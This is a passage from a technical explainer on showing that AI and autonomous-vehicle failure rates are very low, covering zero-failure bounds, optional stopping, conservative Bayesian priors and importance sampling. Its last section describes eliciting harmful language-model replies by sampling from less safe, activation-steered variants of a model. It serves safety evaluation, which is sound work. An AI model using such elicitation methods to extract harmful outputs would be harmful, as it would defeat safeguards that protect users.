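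The runs must also come from the right distribution. In an abstract for Formal Methods Europe's *FormaliSE 2020 keynote*, the computer scientist Corina Păsăreanu warns that statistical methods may underestimate the effect of improbable inputs. A type of request that occurs once in ten million has a 74% chance of not appearing in three million runs. The bound on p is still correct, since such requests can add at most 10⁻⁷ to p. But if they later become 1,000 times as common, they could add 10⁻⁴, and the failure-free runs would not have revealed that risk.

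The judge's false flags make the bound higher than necessary, and its missed failures make it too low. If the judge catches a share s of real failures and flags nothing in n runs, we can conclude only that p is below about 3/(ns).

### Stopping when the result looks good

An evaluator might want to report that p is below 10⁻⁶ when it actually equals 10⁻⁶. The evaluator plans three million runs, which gives a 5% chance of seeing no failures and making a false report. If one run fails, the evaluator continues to 4.7 million and applies the bound for one failure. If another run fails before then, the evaluator tries again at 6.3 million, and so on.

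Each of these bounds would be valid if the evaluator had fixed the number of runs in advance. But trying them in turn gives the evaluator several chances to succeed by luck. By 9.2 million runs, where the bound allows four failures, the chance of a false report has risen from 5% to 12%. With no limit on the number of runs, it approaches 100%.

Restarting the count after each failure is worse. At p = 10⁻⁶, an evaluator who does this needs 19 million runs on average to get three million in a row without a failure.

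One remedy is to divide the permitted error among all the points at which the evaluator might stop. PROVERO does this by dividing δ by the largest number of tests it could perform. An evaluator who plans to check the data five times could allow a 1% error at each check, and would then need 4.6 million runs without a failure to stop at the first.

A more flexible remedy uses a score like Wald's. The evaluator divides the probability of the results if p = 10⁻⁷ by their probability if p = 10⁻⁶. If p is 10⁻⁶ or more, this score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or favors the house. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The evaluator can therefore check the score after every run and report that p is below 10⁻⁶ as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false report over the whole test.

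| Failures so far | Runs needed if the number is fixed in advance | Runs needed if the evaluator may stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 3.3 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 5.9 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 8.4 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 11.0 million |

If no run fails, an evaluator who wants to be free to stop at any time needs only 11% more runs. If a test produces more failures than expected, the evaluator can also extend it without invalidating the result.

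Both remedies require a complete record of the tests. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model that all have p = 10⁻⁶, about one of them will complete three million runs without a failure, and its results will look the same as a much safer model's. Dividing the 5% among the 20 versions corrects for this and raises the requirement to six million runs without a failure for each version. An outside reader can apply this correction only if the developer discloses the other 19 tests.

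## Adding prior evidence when testing is too short

By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about three billion runs without a failure to show that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁹. Reliability engineers faced requirements of this size long before chatbots, the best-known being a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour for civil aircraft. In the early 1990s, two papers argued that no practical amount of testing could show that complex software meets such a limit. Researchers later worked out how to combine a short test with what an assessor already knows about the system.

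### The ultra-high reliability argument

The two papers are *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

1. Some software needs an extremely low failure rate. Even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.
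2. Software fails because of design faults. Engineers cannot calculate the effect of these faults from the lifetimes of parts, and they cannot speed up the test by raising the load, as they might with a metal beam.
3. The main direct evidence is therefore the system's record in operation, and the best possible record contains no failures.
4. A failure-free record supports predictions only about a period of similar length.
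5. Nobody can run a system for a billion hours before releasing it.

The limit on predictions comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, so its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Suppose also that the assessor starts with no opinion and treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging e^(−λt) over this density gives

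chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has even odds of running for another 1,000 without one, and even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing first. The formula also works with runs in place of hours. If a model completes three million runs without a failure and then handles a billion requests a day, it has even odds of failing within about four minutes and a 0.3% chance of getting through the first day without a failure.

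Only a very strong prior belief would change these numbers. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 hours. This assessor essentially has to believe that the system meets the target before the test begins.

Butler and Finelli calculate how long testing would take. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

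Developers can multiply the failure probabilities of redundant components only if the components fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million executions, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹². But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. Showing directly that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable. Similarly, when a developer uses a second model to filter the outputs of a first, their failure rates multiply only if the filter's misses are unrelated to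 the first model's failures.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft computers because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At one cent per run, three million clean runs cost $30,000 and three billion cost $30 million. The argument therefore doesn't rule out testing for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per reply. It is a much stronger objection when each trial is slow or expensive, as with an agent run that lasts a day.

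For example, Kalra and Paddock calculated in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show with 95% confidence that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without one. The developer Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles when Zhao, Salako and colleagues compared this figure with their own in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

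### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian inference represents this knowledge as a prior, which gives the probability of each possible value of p before the test. Updating the prior with the test results produces a posterior, which gives these probabilities after the test.

Few assessors can defend a complete prior. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that p is at most 10⁻⁷ and has no view on the other 10%. If that 10% lies at p = 10⁻³, a million runs without a failure remove almost all of the doubt. If it lies just above 10⁻⁶, the same runs leave substantial doubt. The assessor has no evidence for choosing between these priors, and a test without failures does little to correct a bad choice.

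In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, instead of choosing a full prior. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method then uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

In the simplest case, the assessor has prior confidence θ that p is at most ε, and wants to claim that p is below a less demanding target p\*. The model has completed n runs without a failure. The worst prior follows from two observations:

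- The probability θ can lie anywhere between 0 and ε. A model with p = ε is the least likely of these to complete n clean runs, so the worst prior puts all of θ at ε.
- The remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. Any part of it below p\* would support the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it above p\*. It puts it only just above, because a model there has the best chance of passing the test anyway.

Bayes' theorem then gives

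confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p\*)ⁿ].

For θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁷, p\* = 10⁻⁶ and a million clean runs, the first term is 0.9 × e^(−0.1) = 0.814 and the second is 0.1 × e^(−1) = 0.037. The confidence is 0.814/0.851, or 95.7%. Reaching 95% with the zero-failure bound takes three million clean runs, although that 95% describes the testing procedure, while the 95.7% is a probability about the model.

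| Prior confidence θ that p ≤ 10⁻⁷ | Clean runs for 95% confidence that p < 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor whose prior confidence in the claim is below about 56% needs more runs than the zero-failure bound requires. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no runs, but then the prior is the only support for the claim.

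Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. An assessor who is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to claim that it is at least as safe. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, notes that no amount of testing supports a bound below ε. The assessor has given no reason to believe in any value below ε, so the worst prior assigns no probability to those values.

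A failure during the test lowers confidence more here than in an ordinary calculation. The worst prior moves the 90% probability from 10⁻⁷ down to the lowest p that the assessor considers possible, because a nearly perfect model is the least likely to have produced the failure. If p = 0 is possible, one failure reduces the confidence to zero and no number of later successes can restore it, so the assessor must also state a lower limit. With a limit of 10⁻⁹, one failure raises the requirement in the example from 830,000 runs to 7.7 million. For self-driving cars, showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths takes 5 billion miles with Kalra and Paddock's approach and 79 billion with the conservative method, even with 90% prior confidence.

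The worst prior also depends on the claim. For the expected failure rate after only 10,000 clean runs, the prior with 10% of its probability just above 10⁻⁶ gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. A prior with that 10% near 10⁻⁴ fits the same beliefs but gives 4 × 10⁻⁶, about 21 times as much. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses the worst prior from one claim for another will be too optimistic.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case prior for predicting future runs when the assessor has assigned probabilities to any number of ranges of p. In the running example, after a million clean runs, their formula gives at least an 88% chance that the next million will also be clean. An assessor who started with no opinion would give 50%.

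In 2026, Salako and Muhammad extended the conservative method to logs like the vehicle monitor's, which leave out the type of each failure. Their version treats the missing type as another unknown.

### When the tests may be correlated

The calculations so far assume that runs are independent. An assessor might doubt this because the test inputs could all be easy, or because the judge could be missing every failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor express this doubt as a probability. Its model has two unknowns, the failure probability p and the probability that one failure immediately follows another. Failures cluster if the second probability is larger than p. In the extreme case, either every run fails or every run succeeds, so the probability of seeing no failures is 1 − p however many runs there are.

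Suppose the assessor in the running example assigns a 0.1% probability to correlated runs. The worst prior puts this 0.1% on the extreme case, with p just above 10⁻⁶. With this prior, confidence rises at first but later collapses.

| Runs without a failure | Confidence that p < 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 95.6% |
| 7 million | 99.8% |
| 50 million | 86% |
| 100 million | 4% |

A model with p = 10⁻⁷ should fail about ten times in 100 million independent runs. The chance of no failures is about 1 in 22,000, so a faulty test is the better explanation. The collapse is this large partly because the method is cautious, and the worst prior puts no probability on values of p far below 10⁻⁷. But a real tester would still have good reason to check the judge after 100 million runs without a flag.

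The collapse does not occur if the system could be free of faults. Salako and Zhao give the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, which may be simple enough for an assessor to assign a substantial probability to p = 0. An endless record without failures is as likely with a perfect system as with a faulty test. This exception is hard to apply to a language model, since sampling at a temperature above 0 normally gives every possible reply some probability.

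A few failures can help. If a run fails and later runs succeed, the outcomes cannot be perfectly correlated, and the judge must be able to detect at least some failures. With enough later successes, confidence can then approach 100%, although this may take a very long test. A tester could get part of this benefit by inserting known failures among the outputs and checking that the judge flags them.

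Even a small doubt about whether runs are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on p. In one of Salako and Zhao's calculations, a system completes 100,000 runs without failure, and the 99% upper bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the runs are independent. A 0.35% prior probability of positive correlation raises the bound to 0.1, more than 2,000 times as high.

### What could justify the prior for a trained network

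How much conservative Bayesian inference reduces the testing required depends on θ, which has to come from outside the method. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor could obtain it from the record of similar systems, from simulation, or from verification of a car's safety subsystems. They chose their 90% figure as an illustration rather than measuring it.

**Similar systems.** Littlewood and Strigini ask how far a development method's past successes support its next product. If n earlier products all met the requirement and the assessor started with no opinion, the chance that the next one meets it is

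(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Eight successes would give 90%. However, the assessor must establish that all eight earlier models had p below 10⁻⁷, which takes about 30 million clean runs per model. A popular chatbot handles that many requests in an hour, but judging the replies is harder than collecting them. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce 3,000 false flags per model for people to review.

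The assessor must also decide whether the new model belongs with the earlier eight. Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no measure of similarity between products. This objection seems stronger for language models, since a new one may be larger, be trained on different data and have abilities its predecessors lacked.

Tests and simulations run before the main test can raise θ, but the assessor cannot count the same runs again as part of n. A million simulated runs support a θ for p ≤ 10⁻⁷ only if the assessor already had reason to expect such a low value.

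**Simple safeguards around the network.** In Zhao and colleagues' example, the strong prior comes from a subsystem that is separate from the neural network and simpler than it. This subsystem can bring the car to a safe stop, and engineers can check it by conventional methods. An AI agent can have a similar safeguard. If ordinary code refuses every payment above $1,000, an assessor who has verified that code can be confident that the agent will rarely make a larger one. This works for events that a simple program can recognize and prevent, but not for harmful medical advice, which no simple program can reliably identify.

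For a broad event such as "a harmful reply", a θ of 90% at ε = 10⁻⁷ is therefore hard to defend. Regulators have been cautious even about ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on the software being more reliable than that.

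### Evidence from earlier versions

Developers update their models often, and strictly speaking each update restarts the count of clean runs. Zhao and colleagues extend the conservative method to carry evidence from an old version to a new one. The assessor states θ for the old version, along with a confidence φ that the new version is no worse. Suppose θ is 90% and the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The new version then needs the following number of miles to support the same claim:

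| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor has no separate θ for it. If φ is 10% or less, the worst-case confidence stays at zero however far the new version drives. An extremely long clean record for the old version can also make it harder to show that the new version meets the target, because it suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, and the new version could be worse than the old one and miss the target.

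The main objection is that retraining may remove any basis for a high φ. Littlewood and Strigini raise the same problem for ordinary repairs, where there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate. In their view, the only way to become confident that a repair introduced no new fault is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. They also report that repairs to some large programs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

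A programmer who repairs one function can identify the code that changed, but retraining can change millions or billions of weights at once, and nobody can yet tell what each change does. Comparing the model before and after retraining on 100,000 inputs would reveal a large difference, but it would probably miss a rise in p from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, since we would expect even the worse version to fail only once. An assessor who claims a φ of 99% at this scale therefore needs some reason other than the comparison. The claim is most plausible when the developer changes only a safeguard around the network.

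### Staged deployment

A developer can also collect evidence after release, by giving the model to a few users and expanding access as long as no failures occur. Salako and Muhammad describe Bishop and colleagues' version of this method for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping. At each stage, a conservative calculation gives a lower limit on the chance of operating without a failure over a fixed future period. As the cars operate longer without failing, this limit can rise and the developer can allow more use.

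After a million clean runs in the running example, the 2025 formula for future runs gives at least a 98.6% chance of no failure in the next 100,000 runs, 88% in the next million and 34% in the next ten million. A developer who will accept a 2% risk of a failure at each stage could release the model for 100,000 uses and then recalculate. More clean runs raise these lower bounds, but with ε = 10⁻⁷ the bound for a stage of a million runs can never exceed 90.5%, which is the chance that a model with p = 10⁻⁷ completes the stage without a failure.

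Dividing a release into stages does not make a failure less likely over the whole period. An assessor who started with no opinion gives a model with a million clean runs only a 0.1% chance of reaching a billion without a failure, whether the release has one stage or 70. Small stages let the developer stop after the first failure, before the model has handled many more requests. This requires a judge that detects the failure quickly, and it offers little protection if a single failure would be catastrophic.

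## Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

The tests described so far draw inputs from the distribution that the claim is about. If the failure probability p is 10⁻⁶, almost every run succeeds, and each success adds little information. Importance sampling draws inputs from a proposal, a distribution that makes failures more common, and weights each failure to correct for the change. This can cut the number of runs from hundreds of millions to a few hundred, but it can also produce an estimate that looks precise and is far too low.

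### The identity

Let D(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution, and let C(x) be 1 if x leads to a failure and 0 if it doesn't. Then p is the sum of D(x)C(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x), the probability of x under the proposal, changes nothing:

p = Σ D(x) C(x) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · C(x).

The last expression is the average of w(x)C(x) when x comes from Q, where w(x) = D(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight. To estimate this average, the tester draws n inputs from Q, runs the model on each, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. If Q makes an input 1,000 times as common as D does, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure.

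Each draw contributes p on average, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires Q to give positive probability to every failure that D can produce. The tester also needs to know the ratio D(x)/Q(x), which is easy to compute for simulated traffic, where a program generates every random choice, but hard for real users' requests.

### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal is the original distribution restricted to the failures:

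Q\*(x) = D(x)C(x)/p.

Every draw from Q\* is a failure with weight D(x)/Q\*(x) = p, so a single draw gives p exactly. However, calculating Q\*(x) requires p, the number the tester wants. Practical methods look for a proposal that resembles Q\* and has computable probabilities.

The ideal proposal changes if the same input can lead to either success or failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that it then weights each input by the square root of its chance of failure. If one input always fails and another, equally common one fails 1% of the time, the proposal should draw the second a tenth as often as the first.

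### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model fails if the number exceeds 5. The true probability of failure is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

Take as the proposal a normal distribution with the same width, centered on 5. The weight of a draw x is

w(x) = e^(−5x + 12.5).

A draw of 5.2 is a failure with weight 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and a draw of 4.7 counts as zero. The exact variance of these contributions gives the number of draws needed for a 10% relative error:

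| Center of the sampling distribution | Share of draws that fail | Draws for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct sampling) | 0.00003% | 350 million |
| 5 | 50% | 570 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 46,000 |

Moving the proposal's center from 5 to 8 nearly doubles the share of draws that are failures but makes the estimate much less efficient. Under the original distribution, 93% of the failures lie between 5 and 5.5. A proposal centered on 8 rarely draws from that range, so the estimate depends on a few draws with large weights. More generally, producing more failures does not by itself improve the estimate (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*).

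The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread. For the failures in a sample, it is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of failures if all weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight dominates. In the example, 570 draws around 5 produce about 285 failures, with an effective sample size of about 85. This is close to the 100 failures that direct sampling needs for the same precision.

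Weights become harder to control as the input gets more complicated, because an input's weight is the product of one factor per random choice. Suppose an input also contains 500 normally distributed quantities that have no effect on failure, and a poorly chosen proposal shifts each of them by a fifth of a standard deviation. The number of runs needed rises by a factor of about e²⁰, or 500 million, which cancels the entire gain in the example.

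### The cross-entropy method

In the example, we knew where the failures were. When we don't, the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced, finds a proposal by shifting it toward the failures in stages. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing, such as the shortest time to a collision during a simulated drive.

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal, starting with the original distribution, and score each run.
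2. Keep the worst-scoring fraction, such as 10%. The mildest score among them becomes the current threshold.
3. Weight the kept inputs back to the original distribution and fit a new proposal to them.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches actual failure. Then draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute the importance sampling estimate.

The tester chooses a family of proposals in advance, such as all normal distributions with standard deviation 1. In step 3, the tester picks the member closest to the original distribution restricted to inputs beyond the current threshold. Closest means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, and minimizing that divergence in this case is the same as minimizing a quantity called cross-entropy. For these normal distributions, the new center is the weighted average of the kept inputs.

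In the example, ignoring random variation between batches, the method takes four rounds:

| Round | Center of the proposal | Threshold | New center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 5 | 5.19 |

With 1,000 draws per round, the search takes 4,000 draws and the final estimate another 570 or so. Direct sampling takes 350 million.

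Many failures have no natural score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building proposals from language models, gives the example of an agent that either deletes important data or doesn't. If no run in the batch fails, all the runs have the same score and there is no worst fraction to keep.

### Simulated driving

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to complete self-driving systems on a simulated two-kilometer stretch of highway in California. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove the five other cars on the road. The method could adjust about 500 quantities, including these cars' starting positions and speeds and 404 weights of the network that drove them. Each simulation was scored by its shortest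 time to collision. In the proposals the method learned, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

O'Kelly and colleagues report 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as with direct sampling. The gain in precision was smaller for the rarest event they measured, a time to collision below 0.14 seconds:

| Method | Runs for the estimate | Estimated probability (± standard error) |
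|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1,300,000 | (1.2 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁵ |
| Direct sampling | 100,000 | (2.0 ± 1.4) × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | (2.0 ± 0.9) × 10⁻⁵ |

The last row leaves out the search for the proposal, which used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Direct sampling with the same total of 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 0.45 × 10⁻⁵, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The search is more worthwhile when failures are rarer or when it needs fewer runs. For a second driving system, which steered by camera images, the search used only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs.

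Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved much larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). In their simulation, the surrounding cars behave naturally almost all the time. At a few critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the car posing the greatest danger makes a hostile maneuver. Natural steps multiply the importance weight by exactly 1, so the weight stays manageable even on a long drive.

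Ordinary reinforcement learning could not train such a network, because crashes were too rare for it to learn which maneuvers mattered. Feng and colleagues removed every step at which no crash was close, which discarded 99.3% of the steps in one training task. They trained the proposal with a reward based directly on the variance of the estimate, so the network received no reward for causing crashes that didn't improve the estimate.

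On a 400-meter drive along a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in six million natural runs and once in 310 runs under the proposal. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs on average instead of 190 million. The same proposal worked about as well on a second driving system without retraining.

The estimate was checked against 234 million natural runs. At the measured rate, those runs would contain only about 37 crashes, enough to roughly confirm the overall rate. The comparison of individual crash types is much weaker, because a type that makes up 5% of crashes would appear only about twice.

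Feng and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks and fed it simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that natural traffic would require more than 20 million. Nobody could run that many tests with a physical car, so the track estimates can't be checked directly at this scale. *TeraSim* (2025), a newer traffic simulator, builds on the same technique.

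### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind could not use the cross-entropy method because they had only a yes-or-no failure signal. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough falls from the trained agent to learn a proposal distribution would have taken far more episodes than the 300,000 used to train it.

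The tester trains a network to predict the chance of failure from each starting position, using training records from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. The tester then draws starting positions from the original distribution and accepts each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. The agent does a full run only from accepted positions, and each failure is weighted in inverse proportion to its acceptance probability. This method requires samples from the original distribution but no formula for it.

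The method needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid to get within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time, while direct sampling needed 510,000. For a simulated racing car, the method needed 750 episodes and direct sampling needed 11,000. Uesato and colleagues obtained the true values from 20 million and 5 million direct episodes, which was practical because the failures were not extremely rare.

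For the humanoid, the method reduced the number of episodes needed to find a single failure by a factor of 3,100 in the median case, and the number needed to estimate p by a factor of 34. An estimate has to cover every kind of failure, whereas a search can keep returning to one. The method therefore depends on the final agent failing in ways similar to its predecessors. If training removed the old failures and introduced a new one, the predictor could assign a very low failure probability to the conditions that cause it, and the tester would almost never run them.

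### Missed failure regions

Suppose the model in the example also fails when the input is below −4, but the tester doesn't know this. This second region has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 110 times that of the first. The tester draws 570 inputs around 5 and still reports 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with a relative error of 10%.

Nothing in the sample reveals the mistake. The standard error is small, the effective sample size is 85, no weight is unusually large, and repeating the test gives the same answer. These checks use only inputs drawn from the proposal, which produces a value below −4 about once in 10¹⁹ draws.

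The estimator is still unbiased. If a draw did fall below −4, its weight would be around 3 × 10¹⁴, and the estimated probability would be about 500 billion. Averaged over all possible repetitions, these absurd estimates exactly make up for the failures that the other runs miss. But a tester who runs the test will get the low answer, and so will anyone who repeats it.

One check that does give a warning is the average weight over all draws, including successes. It should be 1, but in this test it would usually be below 0.1, which shows that the draws have missed most of the original distribution. However, the average would be just as low if there were no second region and the estimate were correct, because any proposal that concentrates on rare inputs produces a low average.

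Arief and colleagues warn that general-purpose methods, including cross-entropy, can produce this kind of undetected underestimate. O'Kelly and colleagues report a possible case for the camera-based system, where at a threshold of 0.24 seconds cross-entropy gave (1.9 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁴ and direct sampling gave (4.3 ± 0.9) × 10⁻⁴. Across the two comparisons, the cross-entropy estimate was lower at seven of the eight thresholds. Estimates at different thresholds share runs, so this pattern could be chance, but a proposal that missed some failures would also produce it. Feng and colleagues found a clearer case in a version of their method that collected training data with the same proposal it was learning. The crash rate in the simulation rose during training, yet the estimate from the finished proposal was below the true rate.

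Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) show in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* that a search can concentrate heavily on one kind of failure. They added errors to a commercial self-driving truck's perception of a car cutting in ahead. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 simulated runs. A reinforcement learning search caused collisions in 94.6% of its runs, but these followed similar patterns and required very improbable errors. A second method trained a generative model on the most dangerous runs. It caused collisions in only 3.1% of runs, but these were more varied and far more likely to occur. As with automated red teaming, neither percentage is an estimate of p.

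Newer methods use proposals with several parts so that each part can cover a different failure region. In a test with three failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that an existing method missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. A proposal that drew extreme values more often did much better. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that the bias of two competing methods grew as failures became rarer and samples fewer. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, add a penalty that pushes the parts of the proposal apart. These methods are less likely to miss a region, but they cannot confirm that every region has been found.

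### Mixing in the original distribution

A simple precaution is to draw some inputs, such as 10%, from the original distribution. Each input's probability under the mixture is then at least a tenth of its original probability, so no weight can exceed 10. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly chooses the hostile car's maneuvers from a weighted average of natural and dangerous behavior.

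The mixture's limit on the weights prevents results like 500 billion and ensures that the estimate is, at worst, about as precise as direct sampling with a tenth of the runs. The limit also helps with confidence bounds, because a bound that makes no other assumptions needs a limit on the weight of unseen failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that the uncertainty of an importance sampling estimate is hard to state when there are few simulations, and proposes a bound for this case.

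Even with mixing, finding a missed region takes many draws. In the example, 57 of 570 draws would come from the original distribution, with a 0.2% chance that any of them falls below −4. With a million draws, 100,000 would come from the original distribution, and on average about three of those would be failures below −4, with a 4% chance of there being none.

The draws from the original distribution can still bound the probability of failures that the proposal missed. If 100,000 of them produce no failure outside the known region, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ on the combined probability of all other failures. Adding this bound to the known region's estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ gives a total about 100 times that estimate. Lowering the total to 10⁻⁶ takes millions of direct runs, as it would without importance sampling.

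Getting a smaller upper bound on p from fewer runs requires some knowledge of where failures can occur. Uesato and colleagues get this knowledge from earlier agents. Arief and colleagues assume that making any part of an input more extreme never turns a failure into a success. This lets them train a classifier that marks a region guaranteed to contain every failure, and then estimate the probability of that region. A poor classifier makes the region too large and the bound on p too high, but the bound is still valid. The assumption is plausible for some physical quantities, such as the size of a sensor error, but text has no comparable ordering from safe to dangerous.

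## Importance sampling of language model outputs

Importance sampling can also estimate the elicitation probability of one fixed query, which is how often a language model gives a harmful reply to it. The only randomness is then in the tokens that the model samples. The original distribution is the model itself, and the proposal is a second model that gives harmful replies more often. Anyone with access to both models can calculate the exact probability of a reply under each, whereas the probability of a real user's request can rarely be calculated. A single reply can involve hundreds or thousands of random choices, which makes the estimation difficult.

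### Why long outputs are a problem

A reply's importance weight is the product of its per-token ratios, where each ratio is the token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

Suppose a harmful reply has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 under the original model and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 under the proposal. Its weight is 0.02 × 0.83 × 1, or about 0.017, so it counts as a sixtieth of a harmful reply. The tester has to use the probabilities that apply after any temperature setting or cutoff for unlikely tokens. The prompt adds no factors, however long it is, because both models receive the same one.

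Small weights are not a problem in themselves, but the estimate becomes unreliable when the weights differ widely from one harmful reply to another. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the effective sample size after T tokens is a share

e^(−Tσ²)

of the number of replies. A σ of 0.1 means that a typical ratio varies by only about 10%. With that σ, 100 tokens leave 37% of the effective sample and 1,000 tokens leave about 0.005%. At 1,000 tokens, the tester would need about 22,000 replies to match the precision of one equally weighted reply. This loss is called weight degeneracy.

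The formula is only a rough guide, since the ratios of neighboring tokens are correlated and many tokens are nearly certain under both models. But it suggests two remedies. The proposal can stay very close to the original model, since halving σ to 0.05 leaves an effective sample size of 8% of the samples drawn after 1,000 tokens. Or it can differ from the original at only a few tokens.

### Less safe variants as proposals

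Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the 313 harmful requests described earlier, using the three models already mentioned and two others. Going from one greedy reply per request to 10,000 sampled replies raised the share of requests with a harmful reply from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 16.6% to 99.5% for the small Llama-3.2-1B. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, but more beyond that.

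Shifting each model's activations by an adjustable amount produced a family of less safe variants. A larger shift produces more harmful replies but makes the importance weights more uneven. Two techniques kept the proposal distribution close to the original model's.

The first, mixing, averages the next-token probabilities of the variant and the original. If each contributes half, no token's ratio can exceed 2. The mixture in the previous section limits the whole weight, but this one limits only each token's ratio, so the weight over 100 tokens could in principle still reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

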